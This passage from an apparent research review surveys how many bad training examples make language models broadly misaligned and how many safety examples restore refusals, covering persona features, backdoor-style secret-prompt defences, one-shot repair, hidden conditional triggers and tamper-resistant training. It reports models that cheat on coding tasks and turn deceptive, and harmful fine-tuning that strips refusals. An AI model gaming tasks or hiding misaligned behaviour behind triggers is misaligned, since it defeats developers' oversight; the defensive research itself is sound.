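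Far fewer bad examples are enough to make a model broadly misaligned when the dataset contains no good ones. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B for one pass on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice. About 45% of its answers to the OpenAI team's questions were then misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the same data, or 295 examples, gave a slightly higher rate. At their batch size of 16, that is 19 gradient steps.

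Training on 1% of the data, or 59 examples, caused little misalignment. But those examples fill only four gradient steps, and the learning rate takes ten steps to reach its full value. When the researchers repeated the 59 most influential examples until the model had taken as many steps as with the full dataset, most of the misalignment returned. Repeating the 59 least influential examples as many times barely increased misalignment.

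| Study | Model and subject | Bad examples | All examples | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, health or code | 300 | 6,000 | None measured |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, health | 1,500 | 6,000 | Mild |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, code | 4,500 | 6,000 | Mild |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o, finance, health or law | 5,400 | 6,000 | Noticeable |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o, code | 5,400 | 6,000 | None |
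| Paulo and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B, careers | 59 | 59 | Little |
| Paulo and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B, careers | 295 | 295 | Slightly above 45% |
| Paulo and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B, careers | 5,900 | 5,900 | About 45% |

Because every mixture had 6,000 examples, neither set can show whether the number of bad examples or their share matters more. Comparing the studies suggests that the share does. About 300 bad examples alone were more than enough to misalign Olmo 3, while 300 mixed with 5,700 good ones produced no measurable misalignment in GPT-4o. This evidence is weak because the models, subjects and judges all differ, but it agrees with what Clarke and colleagues found when they diluted bad data that had no trigger.

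### The persona feature

Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o's internal representations that became substantially more active when only 5% of the health or code answers were bad, well before the model's own answers became misaligned.

They found it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers use the method because many of these directions, called features, turn out to correspond to something a person can recognise. This dictionary had 2.1 million features, which the autoencoder learned from GPT-4o's representations of pretraining text. The search for the relevant ones had three steps:

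1. The researchers gave the 44 test questions to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most.
2. They added each feature's direction to the original model's representations as it wrote, a technique called steering. Ten features produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Steering in the opposite direction made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.
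3. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly, to work out what it represented.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so it was named the "toxic persona". It also responded to prompts meant to get around a model's safety training by having it play a character. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm or satire, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

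This suggests why narrow data has broad effects. Pretraining text contains many kinds of character, and a character who gives dangerous medical advice is likely to behave badly in other ways too. Strengthening that character makes every bad answer in the dataset more probable at once, which lowers the training loss quickly, but it also makes the character's other bad behaviour more probable. The reasoning model o3-mini offers some support for this explanation. After reinforcement learning for wrong answers, it sometimes referred in its written reasoning to playing a "bad boy" or some other persona.

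In the main comparison, the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. But the researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for and had questions that elicited it. In a more realistic test, they ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100.

No single feature accounts for the whole effect. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase its factual errors, and none of the fine-tuned models behaved exactly like GPT-4o steered with one feature. The toxic persona feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests. The feature's increased activity at 5% bad data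 is therefore a reason to test a model further, but it doesn't establish that the model will give misaligned answers.

### Harmless facts and answers the model disbelieves

A dataset can change a model's persona without containing any bad advice. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model on archaic bird names, which gave it a 19th-century persona like the one in Clarke and colleagues' experiment. Another of their datasets contained 90 facts about an unnamed person, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. Each fact was harmless and fitted many people, but together they matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model fine-tuned on them adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. Checking the examples one at a time would have given no reason to remove any of them.

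Wrong answers to harmless questions can have a similar effect. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. They sorted the answers for each subject into five levels of wrongness, with at least 1,672 questions at every level. When they trained the model on the mildest mathematics errors, 4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% for the worst errors. The number of training examples is therefore a poor predictor of misalignment here unless we also know how wrong the answers are.

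Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think a model's misalignment depends on how strongly it disbelieves the answers it learns to give. They measured belief by the probability the model assigned to a wrong answer when the correct one was also available. In all four subjects, the less probable the wrong answers were before training, the more misaligned the model became. After training, it gave wrong answers to new questions but still preferred the true ones in multiple-choice tests. The effect of improbable answers resembles a result from Sun and colleagues, who found that training on improbable texts has a larger effect on a model's behavior in unrelated contexts.

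A second experiment changed one fact at a time, as a developer might when updating a model's knowledge. For each of 12 events, the researchers made two datasets that asserted the same false outcome. For one, they instructed a model to assert the falsehood without admitting that it was false. For the other, they described to the model a world in which it was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning. The second dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and it usually left the fine-tuned model with a weaker belief in the true outcome. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets, compared with at least 76% of overtly harmful medical or financial advice.

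The link with belief is still a correlation, and very wrong answers differ from mildly wrong ones in other ways. One of the mildest trivia errors placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one of the worst said it was floating in the Gulf of Mexico. Answers like the Gulf of Mexico one could teach a model that it is playing a sarcastic or unserious character, which would fit the persona explanation equally well.

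The OpenAI study also found a slightly different pattern, in which subtly wrong advice caused a little more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The scoring may partly explain this, because models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers. The grader classed such answers as incoherent, and the researchers replaced them with new samples.

### Which bad examples carry the effect

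Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too long, so most methods compare gradients, as He and colleagues did to find harmless examples that weaken refusals. One family of methods, influence functions, also corrects for the curvature of the loss:

influence(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

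Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on example z, ∇φ is the gradient of the behaviour, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the example more weight in training should strengthen the behaviour. H is far too large to compute for a language model, so Paulo and colleagues used an approximation. They checked the scores by removing examples and retraining, with 12 runs for each selection.

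Removing a random 20% of the career advice examples barely changed the 45% misalignment rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. A model can therefore become more misaligned after training on fewer bad examples, apparently because the less influential examples dilute the more influential ones. A model trained only on the less influential examples still becomes misaligned.

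The differences are larger when the chosen examples make up the whole dataset. Compared with training on a random tenth of the data, training on the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. But removing the most influential fifth still left nearly nine-tenths of the misalignment, so the effect doesn't come from a few especially bad examples that a developer could find and delete.

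It is hard to tell how influential an example will be by reading it. Removing the answers that a safety classifier rated most harmful had no significant effect. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by such qualities worked less well than using the influence scores. Paulo and colleagues have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential. Different models also rank the examples differently. For career and education advice, two models' rankings were sometimes negatively correlated, while separate runs of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. A developer would therefore have to recalculate the scores for each model.

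Replacing examples may work better than deleting them. In *GhostBusters*, a November 2026 post, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied traits that a student model picks up from a teacher model's answers, which can happen even after a filter removes every answer that obviously shows the trait. They used pairs of datasets, one from a teacher with an added preference and one from a clean teacher. Replacing a small share of the documents sharply weakened the trait.

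*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports a similar contrast in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data for a version of Google's Gemini. Replacing the answers to small sets of prompts with answers from a different teacher model removed two inherited traits, but dropping the same prompts did not. This may be because the rest of the data still carries the trait in both cases, but the replacement answers add evidence against it. These traits are not emergent misalignment, and nobody has yet shown that small replacements would work as well on bad advice.

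### Model size, early stopping and training loss

Schreiber and Goldstein question how common emergent misalignment is. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. They reproduced the original result in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion) and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned in both runs. Three more did so in one run. The effect tended to be larger in larger models (a correlation of 0.67), mainly because of those with more than 200 billion parameters.

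Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment appeared late in training. In both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, the model had learned at least 93% of the narrow task by step 8 of about 40, after roughly 1,000 examples, and was not yet significantly more misaligned than the secure-code version. Across the seven affected runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before misalignment became significant. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore regard emergent misalignment as a result of overtraining and recommend stopping early. OpenAI does not give customers the checkpoints needed to do this with GPT-4o, but lowering the learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

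When the researchers trained models on reckless medical advice, they found no size threshold, and early stopping didn't solve the problem. All 12 models became misaligned, and no checkpoint retained 90% of the task performance without misalignment. The researchers attribute the difference to overlap between the medical data and test questions about safety and harm. But Paulo and colleagues misaligned small models with wrong career advice, which overlaps much less with such questions, so the apparent minimum size may be specific to insecure code. A checkpoint without significant misalignment could also have some that the test was too small to detect.

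Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment closely follows how well a model has learned the narrow data. They fine-tuned models, including two Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters, on several narrow datasets. In most cases, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as training loss fell. They then fine-tuned one of the models on risky financial advice with five learning-rate schedules, hoping that one would reduce broad misalignment. None gave meaningfully better alignment at the same or lower loss.

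The two studies may be compatible, because a model's score on a task can level off while its training loss keeps falling. But if misalignment depends on the loss, some of the difference between datasets could come from how easily a model learns them. Olmo 3 gave bad advice in the field it had trained on about 95% of the time, but just under 80% when it trained on only the least influential fifth of the data. The model learned both the narrow and the broad behaviour less well from those examples.

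Ordinary human-written data can also cause some misalignment, which makes it even harder to tell how many bad examples are needed. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment and some incoherence in GPT-4o after only 5 to 10 steps on benign human-written data. Without a control model fine-tuned on good answers from the same source, researchers can blame bad examples for changes that good ones would also have caused.

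## How many safety examples preserve or restore safe behaviour

Safety training can need as few examples as harmful training. A few hundred safety examples in a dataset of 20,000 teach a model to refuse most harmful requests, and a single one can restore refusals after harmful fine-tuning. But a model repaired this way can pass a safety test and still show some of the bad behaviour when a prompt resembles the bad training data.

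### Mixing safety examples into the training data

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 instructions from Alpaca. They took harmful questions from a public Anthropic collection and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn them into instructions and write safe answers, most of which were refusals. After checking the answers by hand, they fine-tuned two LLaMA models and Falcon-7B on each mixture for four passes through the data. A few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made the models substantially safer with no significant loss on standard tests of ability.

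Adding too many safety examples made the models refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, such as asking how to kill weeds. Bianchi and colleagues tested for this with 50 prompts from XSTest, a set of safe questions that contain alarming words. If such words appear in training mainly in requests the model should refuse, it may learn to refuse because of the words alone.

The models in this experiment had no prior safety training, so the result measures how many examples are needed to teach refusals, which may differ from the number needed to preserve them.

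Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for the most useful examples in the same collection. They used a classifier to sort its 2,483 examples into four types, by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. They added 50 examples of one type at a time to 20,000 Alpaca instructions. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm more than any other type, including answers that complied with a harmful request in a harmless way.

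They also had a language model label each example with one or more categories of harm, and tried three ways of covering the categories: drawing equal numbers from each at random, taking the examples closest to each category's average representation, and taking those most similar to labelled examples from a different dataset. The table compares random selection with selecting equal numbers of refusals from each category, for Llama 2 7B. The harm score runs from 0 to 4, and the attack success rate comes from a separate set of prompts written to get around refusals.

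| Safety examples added | Harm score, random | Harm score, refusals by category | Attack success, random | Attack success, refusals by category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 | about 58% | about 58% |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

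The number of examples mattered more than how the researchers chose them. By interpolation, 150 selected examples did about as well as 200 random ones, and with 500 examples, the difference between selected and random sets was within the variation between runs. As the number of safety examples rose, each further example reduced harm by less, and needless refusals became more common.

The study and a version of it titled *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget* both report that 0.05% more training data reduced harm by up to 41%. The 0.05% seems to be an error, because the 41% reduction (from 2.37 to 1.39) came from adding 100 examples to 20,000, which is 0.5%. Those 100 examples were the best-performing selection of that size, chosen by similarity to the other dataset. The same method did slightly worse with 150 examples (1.44), and adding 100 random examples reduced harm by 22%.

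Llama 2 7B, the main model Pham and colleagues tested, is a base model with little safety training to forget, although they present their method as a way to prevent such forgetting. Their smaller comparison of other models is more relevant. With 100 random safety examples, the harm score was 1.80 for the base version of Llama 3 and 0.83 for the version that Meta had already aligned. An aligned model seems to need fewer safety examples, but the study gives no scores for these models without any, so it is unclear how much the 100 examples contributed.

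### Tying a few safety examples to a secret prompt

The only harmful data in those experiments were the requests that the model learned to refuse. Protecting a model takes more safety examples when the same dataset also teaches it to comply with harmful requests. *BackdoorAlign* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples together with different numbers of safety examples, and measured the attack success rate by phrase matching.

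| Safety examples mixed with 100 harmful ones | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 94.9% |
| 11 | 34.9% |
| 100 | 33.1% |
| 200 | 9.8% |
| 300 | 4.7% |
| 11, with a secret prompt | 3.6% |

The model's original rate was 3.3%, so keeping refusals near their original level took about three ordinary safety examples for each harmful one. With the secret prompt, 11 safety examples were enough.

The method uses a backdoor for defence. A company that fine-tunes models for customers puts 150 random tokens before each of its safety examples and adds them to the customer's data. The customer's harmful examples don't have these tokens, so the model can fit both sets by learning to refuse when the tokens are present. The same kind of contrast strengthened the triggers in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. Once the model is in use, the company puts the tokens before every conversation, hidden from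 the customer.

Each of the 11 examples covered one category of prohibited use. The attack success rate was 7.6% when the 11 were chosen at random instead, and 20.7% when a language model wrote them. A meaningful instruction worked slightly less well than random tokens of about the same length, with an attack success rate of 7.3%, and would be easier for a user to guess.

The secret prompt also helped in more realistic conditions, although less completely. When the customer's data consisted of 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 72.0% without a defence, 22.6% with 11 ordinary safety examples and 10.6% with the secret prompt. For GPT-3.5 Turbo trained only on harmful examples, the corresponding rates were 75.6%, 60.0% and 14.9%.

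The protected Llama-2 model's attack success rate rose from 3.6% to 26.2% when it was tested without the secret prompt. Much of the harmful behaviour was therefore still in the weights, and the prompt kept it from appearing. This means the method suits only a company that controls every prompt its model receives.

The defence didn't undo the other damage from fine-tuning either. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions, fell from 82.5% to 69.8% after the attack, and was 69.2% with the defence.

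### Repairing a model with one example

Instead of protecting a model while it trains, a developer can repair it afterwards. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, did this with a single safety example, in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned an aligned model on harmful examples, either alone or mixed with an ordinary task. This produced a damaged model.
2. They collected 256 harmful requests in 11 categories, none of them from their test sets, and had the original Llama-2-7B-Chat write a refusal to each.
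3. They searched these 256 examples for the one that would repair the damaged model best.
4. They trained the damaged model on that example for ten passes, which makes ten gradient steps.

In the third step, the search minimises

KL(original ‖ repaired) on harmful requests + KL(damaged ‖ repaired) on task requests + λ‖w‖²

The first term is small when the repaired model responds to harmful requests as the original did, and the second is small when it still performs the customer's task as it did after fine-tuning. In the last term, w records which examples the search has selected. This term helps while the search still uses fractional weights, but it has the same value whichever single example is selected. The selected example was a general question about getting around security checks, answered with a brief refusal.

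The table shows the share of 330 harmful requests that led to harmful answers, according to a separate classifier.

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After repair | After 1,000 harmful examples | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 100.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 10.6% |

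Using ten times as many harmful examples made almost no difference to the repair. In Llama-2, the repair converged within ten passes whether the model had 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters, and whether it had seen 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples. OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so Zhang, He and colleagues used ten safety examples to repair GPT-4.1. Its attack success rate fell from 96.4% to zero. At least on this test, damage from openly harmful data seems no harder to reverse than the damage from harmless data that Guo and colleagues repaired.

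Repairing refusals took about the same number of gradient steps as breaking them. The repair took ten steps, while Qi and colleagues' ten-example attack on Llama-2 took five to reach 50%. The repair looks more efficient than the attack if we count only distinct examples.

A developer without time for the search could get most of the benefit from almost any refusal. Zhang, He and colleagues tried a refusal from each of the 11 categories in turn on a Llama-2 model with an attack success rate of 95.2%. The worst, about malware, lowered the rate to 16.4%, and the best to 0.6%. Three refusals of more general requests brought it to 0.3% or less.

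In one of the successful examples, someone makes a vague request for something bad, and the assistant replies that it doesn't understand the question, which is hardly a refusal. Training on this example also brought the rates of both Llama models to zero. The researchers conclude that a refusal's meaning matters more than its wording, but this result suggests that the model may be learning something broader, such as giving a short non-answer when in doubt.

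That makes needless refusals the main thing to check. The repaired models kept nearly all of their performance on database queries, mathematics and dialogue summaries, and Llama-2's MT-Bench score was 7.16, compared with 7.15 before the repair. The models clearly don't refuse everything, but none of these tests uses harmless requests that sound harmful, which is where Bianchi and colleagues found needless refusals. All three models in the table also gave fewer harmful answers after repair than they did originally. Adding more safety examples barely reduced harmful answers and noticeably lowered the score on database queries.

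### Why one example can be enough

Zhang, He and colleagues explain the result by the low dimension of the safety gradient. They took the gradient for a safety example and applied singular value decomposition to each weight matrix. This method rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a singular value, σ, that gives its size. The share of the gradient's squared size in the largest k patterns is

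share(k) = (σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_r²)

where r is the total number of patterns. The largest 20 held 86% in Llama-2, 92% in Llama 3.1, 94% in Mistral and 95% in Qwen2.5, although these matrices have thousands of rows and columns.

Some of this concentration is automatic for a single short example. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of one rank-one matrix per token, so its rank can't exceed the number of tokens. We would therefore expect a low rank for a short example about any subject, and the study gives no comparable figures for ordinary examples.

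Two other measurements support the explanation better. First, the patterns from one general refusal overlapped strongly with those from the whole set of safety examples, with scores of 0.84 to 0.94 for the best two examples, where 1 is complete overlap. One refusal thus moves the weights in much the same directions as many would. Second, the researchers added a multiple, α, of the 20 largest patterns to the weights of damaged models without further training. This restored refusals to about their original level when α was between 1.0 and 1.2. Below 0.8 the correction was too weak, and above 1.2 the model began to refuse harmless requests.

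They also prove a bound on the number of gradient steps, t, needed to bring the loss on the safety data within ε of its minimum:

t = O(r × (ℓ/μ) × log[(starting loss − minimum loss) / ε])

Here r is the effective number of directions in which the loss curves, ℓ is the steepest curvature, and μ measures how reliably the gradient points toward lower loss. The number of parameters doesn't appear, which fits the finding that a 70-billion-parameter model needed no more passes than a 7-billion one. However, the theorem assumes that r is small. It also covers only the loss on the safety example, so it can't explain why learning to refuse one request makes the model refuse hundreds of others.

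### Repairing emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment also seems easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI started with a GPT-4o model that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps at a batch size of four, or about 140 examples, only one of its answers (0.1%) was misaligned, and that answer was ambiguous. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after the same number of steps.

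Comparing 6,000 bad examples with 140 good ones exaggerates the difference, because 6,000 was the size of the dataset, not the minimum needed. Paulo and colleagues made Olmo 3 misaligned with 295 pieces of bad career advice, so causing misalignment and reversing it may take similar numbers of examples.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested the symmetry by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. One model was trained on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, while another started with the safe answers. They then asked the models eight unrelated questions and sampled 50 answers to each.

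At first, repair looked both fast and permanent. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign the misaligned model, and it then stayed aligned through a second phase of risky advice. (The count is approximate. The paper places the change at step 5, which at its stated batch size of two would be only ten examples, unless each step combined several batches.)

The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they rewrote the safe answers to match the risky ones in length, the rapid repair largely disappeared. The model still realigned, but it could become misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. The 40-example repair and the lasting resistance to misalignment both came from the data with mismatched lengths, so neither is good evidence of the effect of the safety examples' content.

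This shows how easily a superficial feature of the answers, such as length, can change the apparent number of examples needed. It doesn't explain away the OpenAI result, which came from a different model and different data. Rao and colleagues tested only one model, so it's uncertain how often length has this effect.

### Whether repair restores the earlier model

In the OpenAI experiment, the effects of the bad data faded unevenly, so repair did not return the models to their earlier state. On a wider set of tests, all kinds of misaligned behaviour became less common during the repair, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, even though both looked aligned on the main test. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from the original field reverses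 the bad training, while good data from another field mainly stops it from spreading to other behaviour.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary helpful chats with answers written by GPT-4.1. After 10,000 chats, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions. They then made the test prompts resemble the insecure-code training data by adding an instruction to format each answer as a Python string. The misalignment rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high as without the instruction, while a model that had never been trained on the insecure code had a rate of zero.

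The remaining 0.41% is small, about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), and most of those came from two questions. In the original work on insecure code, prompts that evoked programming raised the rate from 20% to 65%, so the helpful chats evidently removed most of the conditional misalignment as well. But some remained in GPT-4.1 too, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 it persisted after about 43,000 chats.

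Much more misalignment remains when the good and bad data are mixed in a single dataset. The table shows how often GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code mixed with helpful chats.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the coding prompt, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. So a small share of helpful chats was enough to hide the misalignment on the standard test, but even a large share did little to remove it. Training on the chats after the insecure code worked far better, probably because the last stage no longer rewarded the model for writing insecure code.

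A topic in the prompt can also bring back the misaligned behaviour. In another of their experiments, 20% of the recipes in a dataset were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A developer who didn't know about the fish recipes would have little reason to try that question.

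Dubiński and colleagues think that bad data teaches a model both a general tendency and tendencies linked to particular contexts, and that later good data mostly affects the general one. They cite an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that found a much larger gap between contexts in a realistic setting. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning became misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on tests where the model acted as an agent.

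Some conditional behaviour does disappear quickly. Zhang, He and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and attacks with the trigger succeeded 92.7% of the time. Training on a single safety example without the trigger lowered that rate to zero. The difference may be how directly the repair data oppose the bad behaviour. A refused harmful request contradicts what the backdoor taught, while an ordinary helpful chat doesn't show the model how to behave when a prompt looks like code. A repair is therefore more likely to be complete if the developer knows what the bad data contained.

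None of these tests measures how easily a repaired model can be corrupted again. Zhang, He and colleagues don't report a second attack on their repaired models. Rao and colleagues did misalign a repaired model again, but the original model had been vulnerable to the same data, so this would have happened even after a perfect repair. Counting the bad examples needed each time would be more informative. A model that needed fewer the second time would have kept some trace of the first attack, and one that needed more would have gained some resistance.

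## Using harmful examples in advance to change later learning

Extra safety examples do little to slow a later attack. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-chat on 10,000 additional refusals and then on 1,000 harmful examples. At the lowest of three learning rates, a classifier gave the model's answers an average harmfulness score of 0.75, compared with 0.47 without the extra refusals. At the two higher rates, both versions scored about 0.75. Other defences therefore use harmful examples, or at least harmful requests, to change what a model later learns from similar data.

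### What a successful defence must do

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) gives four conditions for calling a model immunized. It measures an attack by its number of gradient steps and lets the defender set the highest acceptable level of harm.

- Resistance: under strong resistance, harmful training never takes the model past that level. Under weak resistance it eventually does, but only after more steps than the attacker can afford.
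- Stability: the immunized model performs about as well on harmless tasks as the original.
- Generalization: the protection holds against harmful examples that the defender did not use, either from the same domain or, more ambitiously, from a different one.
- Trainability: the model learns harmless tasks in about as many steps as before.

The last condition is optional, but without it people would have a legitimate reason to undo the defence. The paper also recommends finding out how small a harmful dataset can be while still protecting a model within its domain.

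### Simulating one harmful step

A developer can prepare a model for harmful fine-tuning by simulating it during safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Booster*, add a penalty to the usual loss, so that training minimises

f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖)]

Here w is the model's weights. The first term, f, is the loss on safety examples, and lowering it teaches the model to refuse. The function h is the loss on harmful examples, and ∇h is its gradient. The last term is the harmful loss after one imaginary harmful fine-tuning step of length α. The bracket is therefore how much that step would lower the harmful loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

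For a short step, the bracketed term is approximately α‖∇h(w)‖, so the penalty favours weights at which the loss on harmful examples has a small gradient. The penalty doesn't require harmful answers to be improbable. The Booster model started with a lower loss on harmful examples than an ordinarily aligned model, but that loss fell much more slowly during harmful training.

The penalty's exact gradient includes second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, so Huang and colleagues treat that part as a constant. Each training step then needs three gradients: one for the safety examples, one for the harmful examples, and one for the same harmful examples after the imaginary step. This raised safety training time from 0.54 to 1.86 hours but added no computation to later fine-tuning.

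In the main experiment, the researchers aligned models with 5,000 safety examples and 5,000 harmful ones, then fine-tuned the models on 900 examples from a film-review task and 100 harmful examples. The table shows the share of unsafe answers to 1,000 harmful requests.

| Model | Ordinary safety training | Booster |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 33.7% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64.3% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 25.5% | 1.6% |

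Accuracy on film reviews stayed within one percentage point. The defence worked less well when the harmless data consisted of general instructions, lowering Llama-2's rate only from 40.7% to 36.7%.

The result also depends on the settings. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the rate for Llama-2 from 8.3% to 72.4%, and raising λ from 5 to 100 increased it to 77.2%. Setting either to zero turns Booster into ordinary safety training, which should give 33.7%, but the two runs gave 31.8% and 27.0%. Differences of a few points between versions of the method may therefore be due to chance.

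Reducing the gradient from harmful examples probably protects a model best when the dataset also contains harmless examples with larger gradients. If all the examples were harmful, AdamW's rescaling could undo part of the reduction. In the main experiment, 90% of the data were harmless.

Booster may also combine well with Vaccine, an earlier defence that uses only safety examples. Vaccine shifts the model's internal representations in the direction that most weakens its refusals, and trains it to refuse anyway. In Huang and colleagues' tests with 500 safety examples and five sizes of fine-tuning dataset, adding Vaccine to Booster lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 45.1% to 41.2%. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* that their combination of the two produced the least harmful content, while Booster alone kept more refusals. But they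 used ten test prompts and ran each version once, so Booster's 50% refusal rate represents five answers.

### Weakening harmful gradients during fine-tuning

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the same goal geometrically, as finding weights in a flat region of the harmful loss, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss much. It estimates flatness with a single step down the harmful gradient, which gives the same bracketed term as in Booster, but it adjusts λ at every step of safety training. λ is zero if the safety gradient already flattens the harmful loss enough, and otherwise just large enough to make up the difference.

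They also checked that the gradients had changed as intended. At the start of later fine-tuning, harmful examples produced smaller gradients than harmless ones in the protected model, but they still produced large gradients in a model with ordinary safety training. This is direct evidence that the protected model learns less from the same harmful examples, at least at first.

Small gradients can still add up over many steps, so Antibody has a second part that works during fine-tuning. For a request x with answer y, it calculates a score

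r = log [p(y | x) / p(refusal | x)]

and gives each example in the batch a weight proportional to eʳ. An aligned model usually finds a refusal more probable than a harmful answer, so a harmful example gets a low score. If its score is 5 below that of a harmless example, it receives less than 1% as much weight.

These scores would become unreliable if the model started to lose its refusals. To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues add a term to the safety training that teaches the model to refuse even after a simulated harmful step. The table shows what each part contributed when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 80% from a mathematics task and 20% harmful. Each row adds a part to the row above.

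| Method | Harmful answers | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Flat harmful loss | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| Weights during fine-tuning | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Refusals after a simulated step | 1.2% | 15.1% |

Booster reached 9.1% in the same test, so the flat harmful loss alone did not improve on Booster. Antibody's advantage comes from combining that loss with the weights, which a company can use only when it runs the fine-tuning itself. Someone who had downloaded the model would leave them out. The weights also make every job longer, in this case increasing the time from 0.26 to 0.46 hours.

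### Simulating a whole attack

One simulated step may be poor preparation for an attacker who has the weights and can train for hundreds. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate 64 steps at a time. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeats the following loop:

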